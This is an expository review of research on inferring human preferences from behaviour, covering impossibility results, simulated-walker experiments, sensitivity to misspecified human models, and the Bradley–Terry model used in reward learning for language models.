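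### What carries over to bounded observers

An observer with unlimited computing power can run any program that a laptop can run. If it cannot recover people's preferences from their behaviour alone, neither can a laptop, a person or a language model. Armstrong and Mindermann's results therefore apply to every real observer who has the same information and makes no further assumptions. Real observers also face the problem in the example of the person who orders cake every day, and the errors that Skalse and Abate found harmful even with unlimited data are harmful for them too.

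This partly answers Ngo, who argued that an idealised process can teach us about a real one only if they are the same kind of thing. That requirement is reasonable if we want to know how a real observer thinks, but unnecessary for a limit on what observers can achieve, since such a limit holds however they think.

A guarantee shows only that some method works, and a real observer may be unable to use that method. Waiting for the person is the best choice for a robot that has the right prior and calculates every expected value exactly. Carey's example shows that a single wrong sign can make this guarantee fail, and in Milli and colleagues' model the approximation is more robust than the ideal. A guarantee carries over to a real observer if the observer has enough computing power to use the method and the method's assumptions are true. For instance, copying a learner's last choice takes almost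 no computing, but the guarantee holds only if the learner is improving.

The impossibility theorem about regret shows that a helper can't rule out a terrible outcome, but it doesn't show that one is likely. A helper who assumes that people like what they choose may be right nearly all the time.

### The assumptions that real observers bring

The obvious reply to Mindermann and Armstrong is that everyone relies on assumptions to interpret other people. When a friend orders cake, we don't seriously consider that they might hate cake and be choosing what they least want. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake, so the problem must be solvable in practice.

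Mindermann and Armstrong agree about the facts but draw a different conclusion. Their theorems apply to people as well as machines, so if people succeed at inferring preferences, they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Mindermann and Armstrong call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as a good reason or a mistake. For example, people who blush and curse have probably failed to get something they wanted. Once an observer has a few assumptions like this, preferring simple explanations helps again, because it is simpler to suppose that most cases of embarrassment mean the same sort of thing.

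Strong assumptions can make the problem much easier. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss an experiment by Owain Evans and colleagues, in which simulated people with different tastes walked around a small town with vegetarian cafés, doughnut shops and noodle bars. Some gave in to doughnuts on the way to a healthier meal. The observer considered only six kinds of planner, none of them anti-rational, and inferred both the planner and some of the preferences fairly well. It still couldn't always tell whether someone had given in to temptation or was choosing very erratically.

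An assumption about what people want can also remove one of the problems that Skalse and Abate found. If only one event in the environment brings reward, a wrong belief about how much someone values the future doesn't matter, because the best behaviour is the same at every discount rate. But this assumption is rarely true of people.

Resource rationality is another possible source of assumptions. If evolution shaped people to make good use of limited time and memory, researchers could predict people's mistakes and treat the rest of their behaviour as evidence of what they want. Mindermann and Armstrong think this would be extremely difficult in practice. It would also require human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly false.

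So the reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks the theorems make it hopeless to infer preferences, but it isn't a reason to expect that better prediction will be enough. A program could learn to predict which of their choices people will later call mistakes, but its designers would still have to decide whether to believe those judgements. That decision matters because people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

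## Inferring human preferences: what the experiments show

The theorems show that an observer needs some assumption about how people make mistakes, but they don't settle how much harm a slightly wrong assumption does in practice, or whether a program could learn a better one. Researchers have mostly tested this on simulated people because, as *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) explains, the experimenter chooses their preferences and so can check the answer. To check an answer about real volunteers, the experimenter would need to know what they really want, and could find out only by interpreting what they do or report.

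### Past the doughnut shop

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a program that allows for false beliefs and weak will as well as random errors. Its simulated people walk through a small town to find lunch, and they discount the future in a way that makes them change their minds. Suppose someone divides the value of a reward that is d days away by 1 + d. They would take $100 now (worth 100 to them) over $110 tomorrow (worth 55). But a month ahead, they would choose $110 in 31 days (worth 3.44) over $100 in 30 days (worth 3.23).

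A naive person of this kind doesn't expect to change her mind. She takes the shortest route to the vegetarian café, which passes a doughnut shop, and gives in when she gets near the shop. A sophisticated person knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids it. The program uses Bayes' rule to work out which combinations of tastes, beliefs, discounting and randomness best explain the walks.

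In one test, a person ate doughnuts on two walks and took the long way round to the café on a third. An observer who allows only for random errors concludes that she prefers doughnuts. The program assigned a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, since the detour is hard to explain otherwise. When Evans and colleagues showed the same walks to 50 volunteers, 54% said she preferred the café. They give a margin of error of 7 percentage points, but for 50 people it should be about 14, so the vote is compatible with an even split. An even split would still suggest that many of the volunteers weren't just counting visits.

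In another test, 71 volunteers wrote their own explanations of a single walk. They often suggested a false belief, for instance that the person didn't know a nearer doughnut shop was open. The three kinds of explanation that the program rated most likely were also the three that volunteers gave most often. This is good evidence that the program interprets behaviour as people do, but people could be wrong about one another. Evans and colleagues wanted researchers to find a better standard than human judgement.

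### Learning the biases from data

A student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. A program that accounts for impatience but not for overoptimistic planning might wrongly infer that the student enjoys writing at night. Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a program could learn them in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*.

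The experiments used twelve kinds of simulated walker on 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. One kind walked optimally, and five had a bias, such as looking only a few steps ahead. The other six were the same but with Boltzmann-rational noise. A neural network learned to imitate a walker's planning, and the program then searched for the rewards that would make the network behave as the walker did. The table shows how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect using the inferred rewards.

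| Walker | Network assumes optimal choices | Network assumes Boltzmann choices | Network learns from tasks with known rewards | Network starts from optimal behaviour, then learns | Exact planner assumes optimal choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87% | 74% | 87% | 89% | 98% |
| Naive | 86% | 74% | 91% | 88% | 96% |
| Short-sighted | 83% | 77% | 81% | 83% | 88% |
| Noisy | 9% | 91% | 91% | 91% | 9% |
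| Noisy and naive | 53% | 77% | 99% | 76% | 48% |
| Average of all twelve | 67% | 80% | 90% | 86% | 72% |

On average, learning the biases worked better than assuming either standard model. But the last column shows that an exact planner with no knowledge of biases did very well when the walkers weren't noisy, because most biased walkers still ended up at the best square. For these walkers, the network's approximate planning hurt performance more than ignoring the bias did. Ignoring noise was much worse, because an observer that assumes every step is optimal has to find a reward that justifies even the random ones.

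Shah and colleagues also had the network learn the planner and the rewards together without first training it on optimal behaviour. This version recovered only 2.6% of the available reward for each of the twelve kinds of walker, as one would expect if its planner had learned to ignore rewards. But it predicted 72% of an optimal walker's moves on new grids, compared with 64% for the version first trained on optimal behaviour. The better predictor had inferred almost nothing about the walker's rewards, which fits Christiano's argument that predicting people better wouldn't be enough to find out what they want.

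In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) leave out the planner. They train a network on examples of behaviour paired with the true rewards, so that it learns to infer rewards directly from new behaviour. On the walkers' grids, it came close to a perfect score for every kind of walker. In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and put it somewhere. The network's only input was gestures in which an arm reached towards the right place without picking anything up. Robots trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for robots trained on the true rewards, while robots that imitated the gestures made no progress.

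Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a suitable network, this method approaches the best result that any Bayesian could get from the same behaviour. Training can then replace a theory of human error, but it needs a lot of information about what people want. The robot experiments used 1,280 tasks with up to 10,000 labelled situations each. When demonstrations circled the wrong spot, cutting the training data to 80 tasks with 100 labels each reduced the distance the robots closed from 78% to 2%. The method also requires people to behave in new tasks as they did in the training tasks. Finally, training needs the true rewards, which a simulator can supply for moving a block but nobody can supply for choosing a career.

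### How much a wrong model costs

Every model of people is somewhat wrong, and even tiny errors can matter. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, an arbitrarily small error in the model can make the inferred reward badly wrong. Their proof imagines a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes, but has an unusually strong preference for the exact actions that happen to be in the data.

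Few people are like this, so Hong and colleagues also looked for conditions that rule such cases out. Roughly, they assume that making an option more attractive never puts people off it. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla doesn't switch to vanilla when the chocolate improves. They then prove that

$$\text{expected squared error in the reward} \le \frac{2}{c} \times \text{error in the human model}$$

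where the model's error is the relative entropy between people's real choices and the predicted ones, and c measures how sharply choices depend on what people want. Halving the model's error halves the limit. They admit that some simple navigation problems break the assumption.

To test this on real behaviour, Hong and colleagues asked ten people to play a game in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad, whose position an observer then had to infer. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed they were experts would misplace the pad. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then gave the observer a series of models that ranged from expert play to the imitation. The observer's error fell steadily as the model became more human. This is encouraging, but the unknown preference was a single number, the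 pad's position, and the best model was the imitation program itself, which had also produced the behaviour the observer saw.

These results are compatible with Skalse and Abate's finding that a mild error about how people value the future can lead to a very large error in the inferred rewards. The formula for that kind of error shows that a mistake of the same size matters more for people who plan far ahead. Suppose there are five possible moves and rewards are at most 1. If a person counts the next step's rewards at 50% of their value and the observer assumes 59%, the model's error is at most about 4. If the true figure is 90% and the observer assumes 99%, the limit is 900, which rules out almost nothing.

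In simulations, Chan and colleagues found that a larger error, treating a biased person as merely noisy, could leave an observer worse off than ignoring the person's behaviour and keeping the prior. For example, someone who sees only four steps ahead may go to a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a large one further away. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model concludes that the distant reward can't be much better. In many cases the observer did much better by assuming the right kind of bias, even when it got the strength wrong.

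### When mistakes are informative

A person's bias can also help an observer infer their preferences, if the observer understands the bias. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers merging into traffic, with four equally likely sets of preferences. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever they wanted, so the probability the observer typically assigned to the right preferences stayed at 25%. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead sometimes went off the road to overtake, but only if they cared enough about speed. Seeing whether they did this raised the typical probability to about 50%.

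They found a similar effect in random environments and on a small grid. In the random environments they tried eight kinds of irrationality, and seven of them, at some setting, made behaviour reveal more than perfectly rational behaviour did. The exception was a distorted view of gains and losses. The observer has to know the bias to benefit from it. An observer who mistook the short-sighted drivers for careful planners would draw the wrong conclusion from the same overtaking.

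*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) complements *Human irrationality* by proving that preferences can be easier to infer from harder, more uncertain decisions. Suppose a doctor treats patients whenever the chance of disease is above 20%. She must think that missing a case is four times as bad as treating a healthy person, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. If all her patients were obviously ill or well, we couldn't infer this trade-off from her decisions.

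### How far ahead people look

The Boltzmann model ignores how hard it is to notice a good option, so it predicts that a chess player is equally likely to miss a win in one move and a win in ten. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, instead infer both what a person wants and how long the person thought. If someone goes to an orange star when it is easy to find but settles for a blue one when finding the orange one takes more planning, their model infers that the person prefers orange and has limited foresight.

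The observer has to consider every possible amount of thinking, but doesn't need to run a separate search for each one. A search that looks twenty steps ahead passes through all the shorter searches on the way, so Jacob and colleagues can get predictions for every budget up to twenty in the time it takes to run the longest search.

In simulated mazes, their model predicted 44% of moves and a Boltzmann model predicted 20%. This comparison favoured their model because the simulated people used the same kind of limited search. The tests on human data are more impressive. They used chess games and 46,994 rounds of a game in which one player describes a colour for another to pick out. The model matched or beat the Boltzmann model, and the amounts of thinking it inferred correlated with the players' skill and the difficulty of the task. But the players' goals were already known (to win at chess,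 or to be understood in the colour game), so these tests show that the model describes limited thinking well but don't test whether it can discover an unknown goal.

People also look further ahead in some situations than in others. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) model this with several planners that share one reward function but look different distances ahead. A network sets the weight given to each planner in a given situation. They studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people driving on a simulated highway. On road layouts and traffic patterns it hadn't been trained on, their model predicted 65% of the pedestrians' actions and 72% of the drivers', compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight.

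Kim and colleagues report that their method inferred rewards consistent with those from the standard method. In these tasks, the better model of planning improved predictions without much changing the conclusion about what people wanted. The inferred foresight was also related to participants' answers about anxiety and acting without thinking. A theory of hidden limits needs this kind of independent evidence, but participants also completed several other questionnaires and tests, so it would be good to see the same correlations in new volunteers.

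### Comparing two answers

Developers of language models use a Boltzmann model of people on a large scale. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. To connect scores with choices, they usually rely on the *Bradley–Terry model*, which two statisticians published in 1952:

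$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here r is an answer's score. This is the Boltzmann formula for two options with a β of 1.

The formula implies that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) shows how this can fail when developers pool several people's choices. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each person is consistent, but two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can put A above B, B above C, and C above A, so the best fit gives all three answers the same score. The model then predicts an even split on every pair, just as it would if nobody had a preference.

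One remedy is to learn the probability that people prefer one answer to another for each pair, without requiring scores, and then look for a Nash equilibrium, a mix of answers that no other answer beats on average. In the example, this means giving each answer a third of the time. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes reward models that can represent such cycles, and notes that several other replacements for Bradley–Terry can't.

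Pooled comparisons can also hide what kind of disagreement there is. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that comparing answers in pairs isn't enough to identify different types of rater, but ranking three or more can be. For example, if half of a population ranks the answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same is true if all six possible rankings are equally common. But B is nobody's favourite in the first case and the favourite of a third of people in the second.

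A minority may also have much more at stake than the majority. Suppose 60% of users prefer an answer without an allergy warning by 3 units, and 40% prefer the version with the warning by 10 units. Even if every user chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, users pick the version without the warning in 57% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it 0.29 higher. But the version with the warning is better by 2.2 units on average across users. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) explains that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by *Borda count*, which for two answers means by majority, and that this ranking can differ greatly from one based on average benefit.

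Other problems arise even when raters agree. If they prefer accurate answers and the accurate answers happen to be longer, a reward model may learn to favour length. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) attributes such errors to training on the raters' choices alone, without information about which qualities decided them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four answers in which people's choices favour one pair, measured by average log odds, but the fitted scores favour the other. The numbers in this case, the cycle and the allergy example are invented, so these examples show that the model can go wrong in these ways, but not how often it does so in systems people use.

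### Do language models expect people to be rational?

A language model that helps people plan or shop has to interpret their choices. If it expects them to be more rational than they are, it will treat a hasty purchase as evidence of a strong preference. Some models choose more consistently than people do. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that two of the models it studied almost always followed expected value in risky choices, while people's choices varied more. The survey in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) describes models that range from having human-like biases to being closer to economic rationality. The way options are presented influences some of them even more than it influences people.

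These are the models' own choices, however, and a model that rarely makes mistakes can still predict that people will make them. To learn what a model assumes about people, researchers have to ask it to predict their choices, or to infer what they want from choices they have made. Older results suggest that models don't automatically predict these choices accurately. According to *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024), the internal representations of an early 65-billion-parameter model predicted people's risky choices poorly unless researchers first trained the model on such choices. That model is several generations old, so this is weak evidence about current ones. The walkers' grids also suggest that a model could learn to predict choices very well and still misjudge what people want.

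### Is rational choice the wrong starting point?

Most of this research models a person as maximising a reward but making errors. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that this is the wrong starting point. Their first objection is that human errors are systematic. A researcher who lists known biases will miss some, and one who tries to learn biases without constraints runs into the impossibility theorems. They propose resource rationality as the constraint, which would also lead an observer to give more weight to decisions people thought about for longer.

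This would rule out the anti-rational cake-hater by assuming that people are trying to get what they want, the kind of assumption Mindermann and Armstrong said an observer needs. But if someone keeps missing the gym, the observer still can't tell whether they plan badly or dislike exercise without other evidence about how far ahead they plan.

The second objection is that a reward function can't represent everything people care about. Standard reward functions add up the value of each moment, so they can't easily express the wish to keep a promise unless the description of the present includes the promise. They also assume that people can compare any two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where you would risk poverty and a richer one without political freedom. You may prefer neither without thinking them equally good. If you thought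 them equal, a pay rise of £10 a year in the richer country should make you choose it, and for most people it wouldn't.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct preferences from reasons. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by separate standards, such as freedom and security, then weighs these against one another as far as possible, and finally decides. An assistant built on this model could point out that a choice is hard instead of inventing an exchange rate between freedom and money. They accept that the assistant would have more to learn and that choices alone may not provide enough information, since a more expressive model of preferences is generally harder to identify from behaviour. It is also generally harder to compute with.

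The main argument for keeping the simple Bradley–Terry model is that it is a local approximation that developers can easily train on. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defends it on these grounds, without claiming that human values really are single numbers. The model's simplicity also makes new methods possible. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) assume that an expert follows a Boltzmann-type model with a known β. This lets them calculate which situation to ask the expert about next, which reduced the number of demonstrations needed by up to a factor of five in their experiments. If the assumed β is wrong, their guarantee still holds, with an extra error proportional to how far the expert is from optimal.

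Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that learning a reward function can suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value off against another. Developers can partly check whether a task is of this kind. If 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the Bradley–Terry model implies that 88% will prefer A to C. If only half do, the developers need a different model, because collecting more comparisons of the same kind won't make this one fit.
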